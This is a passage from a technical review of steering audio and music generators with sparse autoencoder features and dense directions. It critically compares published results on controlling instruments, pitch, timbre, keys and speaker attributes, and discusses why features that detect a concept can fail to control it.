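Combining concepts reduces control considerably. The SAE vector had MuQ scores of 0.196 for adding piano and 0.181 for adding violin, but averaged 0.114 when adding both. The drop was larger for piano and female vocals, from 0.196 and 0.044 separately to an average of 0.027 together. Some loss is inevitable because two changes have to fit within roughly the same limit on distortion as one.

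An average also cannot show whether all the requested changes happened. A song with much more piano and slightly less violin could score the same as one with a little more of both. Counting the songs in which every concept increased would be more useful for anyone making several edits at once.

### Harmony, rhythm, melody and structure

The four measures that Staniszewski and colleagues tried in place of LPAPS give a closer view of what steering preserves:

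- Harmony compares the strength of each of the twelve notes of the scale over time.
- Rhythm compares the positions of the beats. They left tempo out of this test, since changing the tempo is supposed to move the beats.
- Melody compares the main pitch from moment to moment.
- Structure compares the pattern of which parts of a clip resemble each other.

The scores below are again areas under the curve, with MuQ first and CLAP second.

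| Preservation measure | SAE vector | Dense direction, two layers | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0.032 / 0.018 | 0.031 / 0.019 | 0.023 / 0.018 |
| Rhythm | 0.028 / 0.018 | 0.023 / 0.016 | 0.019 / 0.016 |
| Melody | 0.022 / 0.013 | 0.019 / 0.013 | 0.016 / 0.013 |
| Structure | 0.028 / 0.016 | 0.025 / 0.016 | 0.021 / 0.017 |

The SAE vector leads on all four measures with MuQ. With CLAP, it leads only on rhythm, and the three methods tie on melody.

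Sound quality also stayed nearly the same within the range of strengths tested. An automatic rating of production quality was 7.40 out of 10 without steering and changed by 0.03 with the SAE vector at full strength. The cap on steering strength probably helped avoid the obvious damage that suppression caused in image models. Ace-Step also rescales its activations after each cross-attention layer, which limits how much an unusually long vector can disturb the next layer.

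The table ranks the methods but doesn't show how much of a song they preserve. The area can rise because steering adds more of the concept or because it preserves more of the song, and the scales differ between rows, so the lower scores for melody don't mean that steering changes melody the most. The pitch tracker is also designed for a single melodic line and is less reliable on a full band. The study does not report the share of notes that stay the same at a fixed gain in "violin", which one would need to know how much of the tune is left after adding a violin.

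## Can pitch, timbre, melody or accent be changed without changing the rest?

Researchers can shift the average pitch of a piece or the apparent gender of a voice quite reliably, but something else usually changes too. Few experiments measure everything that should stay the same, so the side effects may be larger than reported.

### Why sounds are hard to take apart

An image generator has separate activations for a dog and the sofa behind it, so a mask can limit an edit to the dog. But a violin and a piano playing together share every audio frame, so a mask can select a moment but not an instrument. Even a single note's pitch, loudness and timbre share a frame, so a direction meant to change one of them is added to an activation that represents all three.

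Some attributes, such as melody, exist only across multiple frames. *What is a melody?* (Cousineau, Carcagno and colleagues, 2014) describes a melody as a sequence of sounds organised by pitch and rhythm, which remains the same melody on a different instrument. Raising every note of a song by three semitones preserves the melody, but swapping two notes changes it, even though the average pitch stays the same.

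Attributes also vary together in real recordings. Stilp, Adames and Shorey (2025), in *Multiple timescales of context influence perceptual sensitivity to common pairings*, note that higher notes tend to have brighter timbres. People with higher voices also tend to have shorter vocal tracts, which raises their formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. Across one database of spoken vowels, pitch and the first three formants shared an average of 77% of their variability. A dense direction made from high and low voices will therefore include formants as well as pitch. Training does little to make an SAE learn separate features for attributes that nearly always change together.

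Listeners also confuse pitch and timbre. Stilp and colleagues asked people to label notes as low or high, and they made more mistakes when a tuba played the high note and a trumpet the low one. Caruso and Balaban (2014), in *Pitch and Timbre Interfere When Both Are Parametrically Varied*, found that each attribute interferes with judgments of the other. So a listener who reports that a steered note sounds higher may be hearing a brighter timbre.

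### Timbre is more than brightness

Timbre is what distinguishes a trumpet from a flute when both play the same note equally loudly. *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* lists the main cues as the shape of the spectrum, the sharpness of the attack, changes in the spectrum during the note, roughness and noisiness. Steering experiments often replace all of this with a single number, the spectral centroid:

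$$C = \frac{\sum_n f_n a_n}{\sum_n a_n},$$

where $a_n$ is the strength of the sound at frequency $f_n$. The centroid is the average frequency weighted by strength, and it corresponds well to how bright a sound seems.

The spectral centroid is used to measure timbre, but it also depends on pitch. A note with components at 200, 400 and 600 Hz and strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 has a centroid of 550 / 1.75 ≈ 314 Hz. Raising the note an octave with the same pattern of strengths doubles the centroid to 629 Hz.

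The centroid can also stay the same when the timbre obviously changes. A recorded piano note played backwards has the same average spectrum, but its sharp attack now comes at the end, and it no longer sounds like a piano.

### Acoustic properties in audio autoencoders

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) connected SAE features to pitch, loudness and the spectral centroid. They trained SAEs on audio compressed by three autoencoders: EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the one used by the song generator DiffRhythm. The audio was about 31 hours of chorales, pop singing, drums, guitar and piano.

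They then measured the three properties in the recordings, divided each into classes, and trained linear classifiers to predict the class from the SAE's features. The chance levels in the table assume that the classes are equally common.

| Property | Classes | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 1.5% | 75–87% |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 5% | 56–63% |
| Loudness, the other two | 20 | 5% | 17–49% |
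| Spectral centroid | 20 | 5% | 17–46% |

Pitch was the easiest property to predict from the features, even though it had the most classes. But the labels came from CREPE, which estimates only one pitch at a time, and over a third of the audio was four-part chorales. For the chorales, a correct prediction matches CREPE's estimate for one voice and doesn't show that the features encode the whole chord.

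The study also doesn't compare these classifiers with ones trained directly on the compressed audio, so it doesn't show whether the SAE makes the properties easier to separate than they already were.

To steer a recording, Paek and colleagues added a classifier's weights for the target class to the sparse code, rescaled the code and decoded it. In their main example, they steered a chorale encoded with EnCodec towards the note C5, towards a brighter sound or towards a quieter one. They report that each edit changed its target and left the other properties largely unchanged, but they give no error figures or success rate.

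The method can also change thousands of entries of the SAE's code at once, because a classifier has a weight for every feature. Such an edit is closer to adding a dense direction, written in the SAE's coordinates, than to turning up one feature for pitch.

Paek and colleagues acknowledge that the centroid is a simplified proxy for timbre. Raising the centroid makes a sound brighter, but it doesn't turn a violin into a flute. The instrument features that Singh and colleagues found in MusicGen come closer to timbre in the full sense, though nobody has measured whether steering with them preserves the notes.

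The same classifiers indicated roughly when each property settles in DiffRhythm. Across 500 prompts, with 32 generation steps, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by the centroid, which tracks brightness. Loudness was still changing at the end. This suggests steering pitch earlier than brightness, but Paek and colleagues did not test steering at different steps.

### Average pitch and note length

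Some of these measurement problems don't arise with the Multitrack Music Transformer, because it outputs notes instead of audio. Each note has a pitch, a length, an instrument and a position in the music, so researchers can read the effect of an edit directly from the notes.

In *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) built dense directions for average pitch and average note length. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between 1,280 examples from the top fifth of an orchestral dataset, ranked by that attribute, and 1,280 from the bottom fifth. They added the directions in every layer.

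At a steering strength of 2, the average pitch rose by 15.5 semitones, and at −2 it fell by 29. Average note length rose from 7.5 ticks (the model's unit of time) to 38.1, or fell to 3.1. Lowering a typical piece by 29 semitones puts its average note near the bottom of the cello's range.

The pitch and note-length directions overlap considerably. Their average absolute cosine across the layers was 0.49 (0 would mean a right angle), and it reached 0.81 in layer 3. If both directions have length one, moving the activation one unit along the pitch direction in that layer also moves it 0.81 units forwards or backwards along the note-length direction. Prokopiou and colleagues link the overlap to the training music, in which high passages often have shorter notes.

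### Does a right angle help?

They tried to separate the attributes with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. If $v_p$ is the pitch direction and $v_d$ the direction for note length, or duration, the method subtracts the part of $v_d$ that points along $v_p$:

$$v_d^{\perp} = v_d - c\,v_p, \qquad c = \frac{v_d \cdot v_p}{\|v_p\|^2}.$$

The researchers compared four ways of steering two attributes at once, using 1,600 generated pieces in total. An edit counted as successful if the averages for both attributes moved in the requested direction. The damage score adds up how far a piece departs from normal harmony and rhythm. They estimate that music stays coherent up to a score of about 3 and resembles random notes at about 10.

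| Method | Both attributes moved correctly | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap from note length | 88.5% | 2.14 |
| Add the original directions | 85.2% | 2.31 |
| Remove the overlap from pitch | 82.7% | 2.45 |
| Adjust both directions equally | 79.3% | 2.68 |

Only one of the three orthogonal versions did better than plain addition, by 3.3 percentage points. If each method had 400 pieces, that is a difference of 13 pieces, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

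There is also a mathematical reason not to expect much. Adding the pitch direction and the adjusted note-length direction gives

$$\alpha_p v_p + \alpha_d v_d^{\perp} = (\alpha_p - c\,\alpha_d)\,v_p + \alpha_d v_d.$$

Within any one layer, adding orthogonalised vectors is the same as plain addition with a different strength for pitch, so it can't produce an activation that plain addition couldn't. Orthogonalisation can make the two strengths easier to set, but it doesn't create a purer direction. Even if two vectors are at right angles, later layers may respond to either one by changing both attributes.

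A more direct test of isolation would steer pitch alone and measure any change in note length. The single-attribute results include only the steered attribute and the damage score, which would not show whether the notes had become shorter.

### Sparse vectors still share features

In *Closing the Loop*, published a month later, Prokopiou and colleagues used SAEs with 4,096 features on the same model. They built a sparse vector for each attribute from features typical of high or low values, discarding those active in both sets. If pitch and note length had separate features, their vectors would overlap little.

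However, the vectors for higher pitch and longer notes shared 51.8% of their features on average, ranging from 26.5% in layer 6 to 75.0% in layer 3. (The paper describes the 51.8% as 958 of 4,096 features, which would be 23%, so the percentage probably excludes features that neither vector uses.) The average cosine was −0.27, so adding the vector for higher pitch tends to partly cancel the one for longer notes.

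One comparison in the study may show this side effect, but its figures seem to be mislabeled. It lists an average "duration" of 66.5 without steering and 59.9 with steering toward longer notes. These look like pitches, because elsewhere in the study average pitches are in the 60s and 70s, while durations are about 8 ticks without steering and 19 with it. If they are pitches, lengthening the notes also lowered the music by more than half an octave. Each average comes from only 20 pieces.

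### The TopK threshold

The TopK rule that blocks weak edits to the sparse code can also delete features that nobody meant to change. Suppose K = 2, the current code is (5, 3, 0), and the steering vector is (0, 0, 4):

| Steering strength | After adding the vector | After TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 3, 0) | (5, 3, 0) |
| 0.5 | (5, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 0) |
| 1 | (5, 3, 4) | (5, 0, 4) |
| 2 | (5, 3, 8) | (5, 0, 8) |

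At a strength of 0.5, nothing changes, because the new feature's value of 2 is too small to rank among the two largest. At a strength of 1, the new feature has a value of 4 and replaces the second feature. The switch happens at 0.75, where the two features have equal values.

If $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the decoder directions of the second and third features, the activation at a strength of 1 changes by $4d_3 - 3d_2$, although the user asked only for $4d_3$. If the second feature helped represent the rhythm, losing it would damage the rhythm even if the third feature were purely about pitch. Adding the decoder direction directly to the activation avoids both this deletion and the threshold.

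Losing one feature matters less with 128 active features than in this example, but steering several attributes at once increases the competition between features. When Prokopiou and colleagues steered pitch and note length together, features for one attribute displaced those for the other, so the team had to double K to keep both.

The study's claim that steering at strengths below 1 has no effect is too strong. A real steering vector also changes features that are already active, which don't have to cross the threshold. In the same study, a fixed strength of 0.5 raised the average note length from 8.0 to 12.3 ticks.

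### Steering with feedback

The controller in *Closing the Loop* gets past the threshold by accumulating its errors. At generation step *t*, the error *e*(*t*) is the difference between the desired and the measured average of the 32 features with the largest weights in the steering vector. The strength is then

$$\lambda(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \sum_{s<t} e(s) + K_d\,\big(e(t)-e(t-1)\big),$$

within fixed limits. $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are constants. The sum is what eventually pushes the features over the threshold. If they stay at zero, the error persists and the sum keeps growing. Without this term, the average strength when steering pitch was only 0.66, compared with 1.14 once it was included.

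Lengthening notes with the controller mainly damaged the harmony. As the notes grew from 8.0 to 18.9 ticks, the share that fit a single scale fell from 94.1% to 84.7%, although changing note length should not affect which pitches the model chooses. A fixed strength of 1.0, close to the controller's average, lengthened the notes more, to 21.2 ticks, and kept 91.3% of them in the scale.

When steering both attributes, the controller moved them correctly in 18 of 20 pieces, and fixed steering did so in 19. The controller's damage score was much lower, at 0.47 compared with 2.19 for fixed steering. But in four further tests, the model had to continue an opening with the opposite qualities. The controller did less damage than fixed steering in two of these tests and more in the other two.

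### Notes, chords and keys

MusicRFM, the dense method from *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, trains a small predictor to recognise, say, the note C from MusicGen's activations. For each training clip *i*, it computes the gradient $g_i$, which points in the direction that changes the prediction most, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

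During generation, MusicRFM adds the leading eigenvector of *M*, which is the direction the predictor is most sensitive to overall. The training clips are synthetic, so their labels are exact.

The researchers generated 250 clips for each class and used separate classifiers to check the results. The table compares steering at the lowest and highest strengths tested, 0.15 and 0.60, with adding the request to the text prompt.

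| Attribute | Chance | Prompt alone | Steering at 0.15 | Steering at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 8.3% | 43.6% | 23.1% | 82.4% |
| Interval | 8.3% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 22.3% |
| Chord type | 25.0% | 26.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Scale | 14.3% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Chord progression | 5.3% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Time signature | 12.5% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 24.5% |

Notes responded to steering far better than anything else. The paper's headline rise from 23% to 82% compares two steering strengths. The prompt alone reached 44%, which is a more useful baseline, and combining it with the strongest steering reached 95%. In a separate measurement of the audio, the requested note had the most energy in 66% of clips at full steering strength, compared with 36% for the prompt alone.

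Here, "note" means one of the twelve pitch classes, such as C in any octave. The goal is for the chosen note to dominate the whole clip, so a clip that plays C continuously would get a perfect score for C.

The attributes that depend on the order of events did worse. The researchers suggest this is because MusicRFM averages the activations over each training clip, which discards the order. A rising scale and a falling one can have nearly the same average.

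When the researchers steered one attribute, the music still matched its text prompt about as well as before, but it often matched less well when they steered two. Steering notes alone at full strength gave a CLAP similarity to the prompt of 0.303, compared with 0.332 for unsteered music. Steering a chord or interval as well reduced it to 0.133, even though the classifier now recognised the requested note in 92% of clips. The researchers think the music became less varied, which made the notes easier to classify.

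Some musical categories are also hard to separate because they share most of their notes. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) studied this in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, using Aria, a transformer that writes notes. They had Aria continue Bach chorales from just before the final chord of a phrase and added dense directions for a different key.

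C major and A minor use the same seven notes, while C major and C minor have the same home note but different scales. Linear classifiers often confused the first pair and were better at telling the second apart. Steering from a major key to the minor key with the same home note was also easier. It required a smaller push and could work from a single layer, which shifted 76 of 118 continuations to the target key. Steering to the minor key with the same notes required several layers, and the music then landed on the new key's home chord in 32% of cases. Silberschein and colleagues checked that the continuations were still well formed but did not test whether the upper melody stayed the same.

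### Has anyone controlled a whole melody?

None of these experiments controls a whole melody with SAE features. The nearest attempt is *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes*, which guides Stable Audio Open through a sequence of seven or eight pitch classes. At every second step in the last 60% of denoising, the method measures how far the audio is from the requested sequence and uses the gradient of its pitch classifier to move it closer.

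Unlike a fixed direction, the gradient has a separate value for every frame and changes as the music forms, so the method can push towards F at one moment and G at the next.

The researchers tested a rising scale, a falling scale and an arpeggio with nine piano prompts each. The detected pitch class matched the requested one in 11.2% of frames without guidance and in 27.4% at the best setting. To check that the gain was specific to the requested notes, they scored the clips against versions of the sequence shifted to other pitches, which matched in 6.6% of frames. Automatic measures showed no loss of sound quality.

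The guidance clearly works, but nearly three quarters of the frames still don't match. Some of these mismatches are measurement errors, because the pitch tracker follows one note at a time and may track the accompaniment instead of the melody. The score also ignores rhythm and octaves, so a tune with notes in the wrong octave could still score perfectly.

MusicRFM can fade from one dominant note to another over 1,500 generation steps, or about 30 seconds, by varying the steering strength. A melody can change notes several times a second, so steering one this way would require much faster switching and a direction for each note. Earlier notes would also still influence what the model generates next.

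Keeping an existing melody is a different task from imposing a new one. Staniszewski and colleagues compared how well steering methods preserve the main pitch in Ace-Step, but they did not compare how much of the melody survives. *AnchorSteer (2026)* reports that steering alone often produces a new track that fits the request but loses the original timing and harmony.

AnchorSteer therefore combines steering with an additional network that guides the music to follow the original's structure. Used alone, that network preserved the structure very well but made instruments hard to change, with an editing score of 0.113. Adding steering raised the score to 0.198 while preserving much of the structure. Because the network uses information about the original to protect the melody, the steering direction doesn't need to affect timbre alone.

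### Age, gender and accent in speech codecs

Speech codecs are a stricter test of isolation, because a change to the speaker's voice should leave the words intact. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered recorded speech in five codecs: EnCodec, DAC, SpeechTokenizer, Mimi and Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer. They compressed each recording with the codec, encoded each frame with an SAE, edited the sparse code, and turned the result back into sound.

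For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they counted how often every feature was active in each group's recordings and selected the 30 features most typical of each group. To make a woman's voice sound male, they set active female features to −α and active male features to +α, where α ranged from 0 to 20. They edited only features that were already active, so this method can't switch on a missing male feature or displace another feature.

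Classifiers then estimated the speaker's gender, age and accent:

| Requested change | Result |
|---|---|
| Female to male | Worked in all five codecs |
| Male to female | Strong in three codecs, weaker in DAC and EnCodec |
| Older to younger | Predicted age fell in all five |
| Younger to older | Uneven; EnCodec's speakers never sounded older than without steering |
| North American to British accent | Worked in all five, but not always more with greater strength |
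| British to North American accent | Mostly worked, with different responses to strength |
| North American to South Asian accent | Modest, with partial reversals |
| South Asian to North American accent | More consistent |

Gender responded most reliably to steering, perhaps because it affects pitch and formants in almost every voiced frame. Accent depends more on how a speaker pronounces particular sounds, and an SAE that processes each frame separately can't represent a pattern that extends over a word.

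Some of the biggest shifts happened at α = 0, which sets both groups' features to zero and so makes the female-to-male and male-to-female edits identical. A shift at this setting shows that the features contained information about gender, but it may result from removing that information rather than adding the other gender's characteristics. The results at higher strengths are therefore better evidence of control.

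Stronger steering did not always work better. When the researchers steered Mimi from a North American towards a South Asian accent, the effect partly reversed as the steering strength α increased. With Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer, young speakers sounded younger at low α and older only at higher α. Wang and colleagues set every selected feature to the same value, whatever its normal range, so a strength that suits one feature may be far too high for another.

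The uneven accent results may have another cause. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Wang and colleagues studied only accent. They found that codecs designed mainly to reproduce sound represent accent mostly in how strongly features are active, while codecs designed around speech sounds rely more on which features are active. The steering method chooses features only by how often they are active and then overwrites their values, so it could miss or destroy accent information in a codec such as EnCodec.

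The South Asian results are also harder to interpret because the accent classifier had no South Asian category. The researchers used its "Other" category instead, so a voice could move towards the target simply by sounding less North American.

In Mimi, 30 randomly chosen features had smaller effects than the selected ones, and almost no effect on gender. This supports the selection method, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the researchers excluded rarely active features from the selection, and editing a random feature has no effect in frames where it is inactive. Random features that are active as often as the selected ones would be a fairer control.

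Wang and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on recordings steered for gender and for North American and British accents, to check whether the words were preserved. Steering generally increased word errors and lowered an automatic rating of speech quality. Larger changes to the voice often did more damage. When the researchers set the gender features to zero, Mimi and Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer shifted women's voices by similar amounts, but Mimi preserved the words and sound quality better.

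## Why can a feature that detects a concept fail to control it?

A feature can detect a concept without controlling it because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct activations, without testing the effects of changing them. Other proposed causes include concepts spread over many features, codes that can't represent a decrease, and dictionaries that differ between training runs. Researchers have tested most of these explanations in language models and only a few in image or audio generators.

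### Training never tests an edit

The main part of an SAE's loss, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, depends only on an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to a changed activation, which the loss does not measure.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers compute $f = 0.01x_1 + x_2$. One feature has the direction (1, 0) and is active exactly when the picture contains a dog. Another has the direction (0, 1) and is active when the picture is dark. If both numbers vary equally, leaving out either feature adds the same reconstruction error, so the SAE's training favors both equally. But the dog feature gives almost no control over the output. Adding ten times its direction changes $f$ by 0.1, while adding ten times the darkness direction changes it by 10.

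Detection and steering also use different vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates.

The same mismatch exists in image models. For example, *CASL* (2026) trains an SAE on a diffusion U-Net to minimize reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, then tests in a separate stage how the SAE's directions change the image.

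A feature's effects can also vary with context, just as they can vary with the denoising step. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a feature's effects are across contexts. It calls some features "pointer-like" because they support the same function in each context without carrying the same information. Adding such a feature may not insert the same content every time.

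### Better detection without better control

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and steering separately in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer, taken from the labels of existing SAE features.

The detection score is how often a method scored a passage containing the concept higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

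| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Dense direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

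Choosing each feature by how well it detected the concept in labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse. This is direct evidence that a feature can be better at detecting a concept without being better at controlling it.

The problem also affects directions that don't come from SAEs. The linear classifier was among the best detectors but steered worse than either SAE feature. ReFT-r1 steered much better than the other directions, probably because its training included the effect of adding the direction to the model.

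### Features that respond and features that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model produce a pattern. Its method for telling the two apart starts with the logit lens, which passes a feature's decoder direction through the language model's output layer to find the 20 tokens the feature promotes most.

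The input score is the share of tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among these 20. To calculate the output score, they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with and without strong steering. Let $p$ be the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is

$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

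One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence after "primary". Another feature, which promoted the word "hair", had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering moderately with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and few features had both.

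Removing features with an output score below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of the features. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of target tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random had no significant effect. But this test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens determine both the output score and the success rate.

Scoring with the AxBench judge is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores for SAEs, but their own run beat those scores even without selection. Relative to that run, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other (a factor of 1.2). Selection also discards concepts whose features score badly, whereas the published scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

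### Do features that are easier to explain steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which other texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

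More interpretable SAEs steered slightly better. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative among the least sparse.

The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, but their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the fall could come from the selection procedure, because keeping the group of features that steered best for each SAE lets chance affect the scores.

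The headline gain of 52.5% over the output score is also misleading, because it is the difference between the two methods' percentage improvements over unselected features. The gains relative to the output score itself were 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models.

TopK SAEs, the type that most image and music studies use, were an exception, with a correlation that was still 0.47 after selection. They were one of 14 subgroups, so this result could be due to chance. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the clearest features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

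Sometimes a feature fails to control a concept because it was mislabelled. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two vision encoders that recognise images but don't generate them. They changed one feature at a time and used a separate decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Two features could be active on nearly the same images and regions, yet one represented whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was. Someone who wanted to add the pattern could easily choose the density feature by mistake.

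In a test of explanations for 1,000 features per setting, a language model predicted which of two similar images would activate a feature more. With written descriptions, its accuracy was 59% to 63% for birds and cars and 71% to 74% for the broader categories in ImageNet, compared with 50% for guessing. For one set of birds with DINOv3, accuracy was 73.0% with examples of high and low activity, and adding the edited pictures raised it to 74.8%. For ImageNet with DINOv3, the edited pictures slightly reduced accuracy. Edited pictures can help identify a feature's meaning, but the measured benefit is small.

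### The dispute over simple baselines

AxBench put SAEs behind both prompting and an ordinary dense direction. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that SAEs could do much better with a different way of choosing and labelling features. The experiments differed in several ways:

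| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A sample of labelled features | Up to 50 of the best matches from each of 11 Stack Exchange forums |
| Labels | Written by a language model | Tags that users gave their posts |
| SAEs | Less sparse | About 10 active features per token |
| Edit | Adds the direction | Sets the feature to a fixed value and keeps the reconstruction error |
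| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

With these changes, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features. Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so a shared strength probably doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels too, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. LoRA might also have improved if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on them.

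AxBench mainly measures how well a typical labelled feature steers, while the reply mainly measures how well carefully selected features can steer. Many features can therefore be poor controls even if the best ones compete with fine-tuning.

The reply also complicates the case for output scores, since removing them from the selection made only a modest difference. A close match between a feature and its label was enough to find many good controls. This is compatible with AxBench, where choosing the best detector didn't help, because AxBench required a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept without a good match.

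Their results may not apply to other models. They had little success steering Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model. The automatic judge also made mistakes. Steering with a feature labelled "ornithology" turned a biography of Walt Disney into the story of a small bird raised among finches, but the judge scored the text zero for concept inclusion.

### Codes that cannot represent a decrease

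In most SAEs, a feature can be zero or positive but never negative. This causes trouble when researchers use an SAE to interpret a dense direction. Suppose one clip contains a violin and another contains a piano instead. If the first activation includes $3d_{\mathrm{violin}}$ and the second $2d_{\mathrm{piano}}$, the difference between them is

$$v = 3d_{\mathrm{violin}} - 2d_{\mathrm{piano}}.$$

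The SAE can't give the piano feature a value of −2. It may instead set the feature to zero or activate an unrelated feature that happens to point away from the piano direction.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a dense steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) misrepresented the vector in two ways. Of the features active on prompts with or without corrigible behaviour, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without it, so the vector should have reduced them, but the SAE gave them a value of zero. The SAE also activated a feature that was rarely active on either set of prompts, because that feature's direction was nearly opposite to the direction of one the vector suppressed.

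The SAE also handled the steering vector badly because the vector didn't resemble a normal activation. It was much shorter, and the subtraction had removed components that are present in every activation. The strongest feature had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for a vector of zeros, so its value came almost entirely from the encoder's offset.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the codes, as the contrast scores for images and music already do. But many methods then keep only the features that increase and discard those that decrease. The SAE vectors that Staniszewski and colleagues built for music also omit the decreases, yet they performed about as well as dense directions, so this omission is probably not a major cause of failure in music.

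### One concept, several features

Feature splitting can leave a concept with no single feature that controls all of it. For example, a dictionary may divide "sad music" among features for slow piano, minor chords and quiet singing. Each feature detects part of the concept, and steering with it changes only that part.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) showed in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that ranking features one by one can miss good combinations. They took the 100 highest-ranked features for a task and replaced the lower half with random choices from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of the mixed sets steered a language model better than the original 100. Some low-ranked features also pointed in nearly the same direction as a classifier for the concept.

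One method adds features whose directions resemble those of the highest-ranked features, giving weaker matches less weight. It improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons across two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, but only by about 1.4 percentage points on average. The splitting of a concept across several features therefore seems to be a small part of the problem in these tasks, unless the method misses many of the related features.

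Even before this improvement, the sets of features beat a dense direction in 20 of the 24 comparisons. This suggests that AxBench's poor result for single features doesn't apply to every way of steering with an SAE.

Musical key is a clear example of a concept without a feature of its own. Lin and Xia, who found rings of twelve features for chords, looked for similar rings for keys. They found one in the music-analysis model MuQ, but its features don't represent keys as a whole. In a song in B♭ major, the relevant feature is active only during E♭ chords, which are built on the fourth note of the scale.

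Such a feature is useful for detection. On three collections of recordings, the ring identified a song's key signature with 51% to 57% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing among the twelve options. But adding an E♭ feature to a music generator might just produce more E♭ chords. Lin and Xia could not test this because MuQ doesn't generate music.

A linear classifier could detect the key's home note in the activations, although the SAE had no distinct feature for it. The classifier may have combined information about several chords. This would explain how an attribute can be easy to predict from activations without having a direction that controls it.

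### A different dictionary each time

Training starts from random values, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can split them into different features. One training run may produce a feature that controls violin sound well, while another may produce several that each control it only partly.

When Lin and Xia repeated their training with different random seeds, the feature numbers and many of the links between features changed. Structures for major chords, minor chords and the E♭-type features remained recognisable in all four runs they displayed, although some rings were incomplete. Accuracy at recognising chords and keys was also similar. The musical structure was therefore more stable than the individual features.

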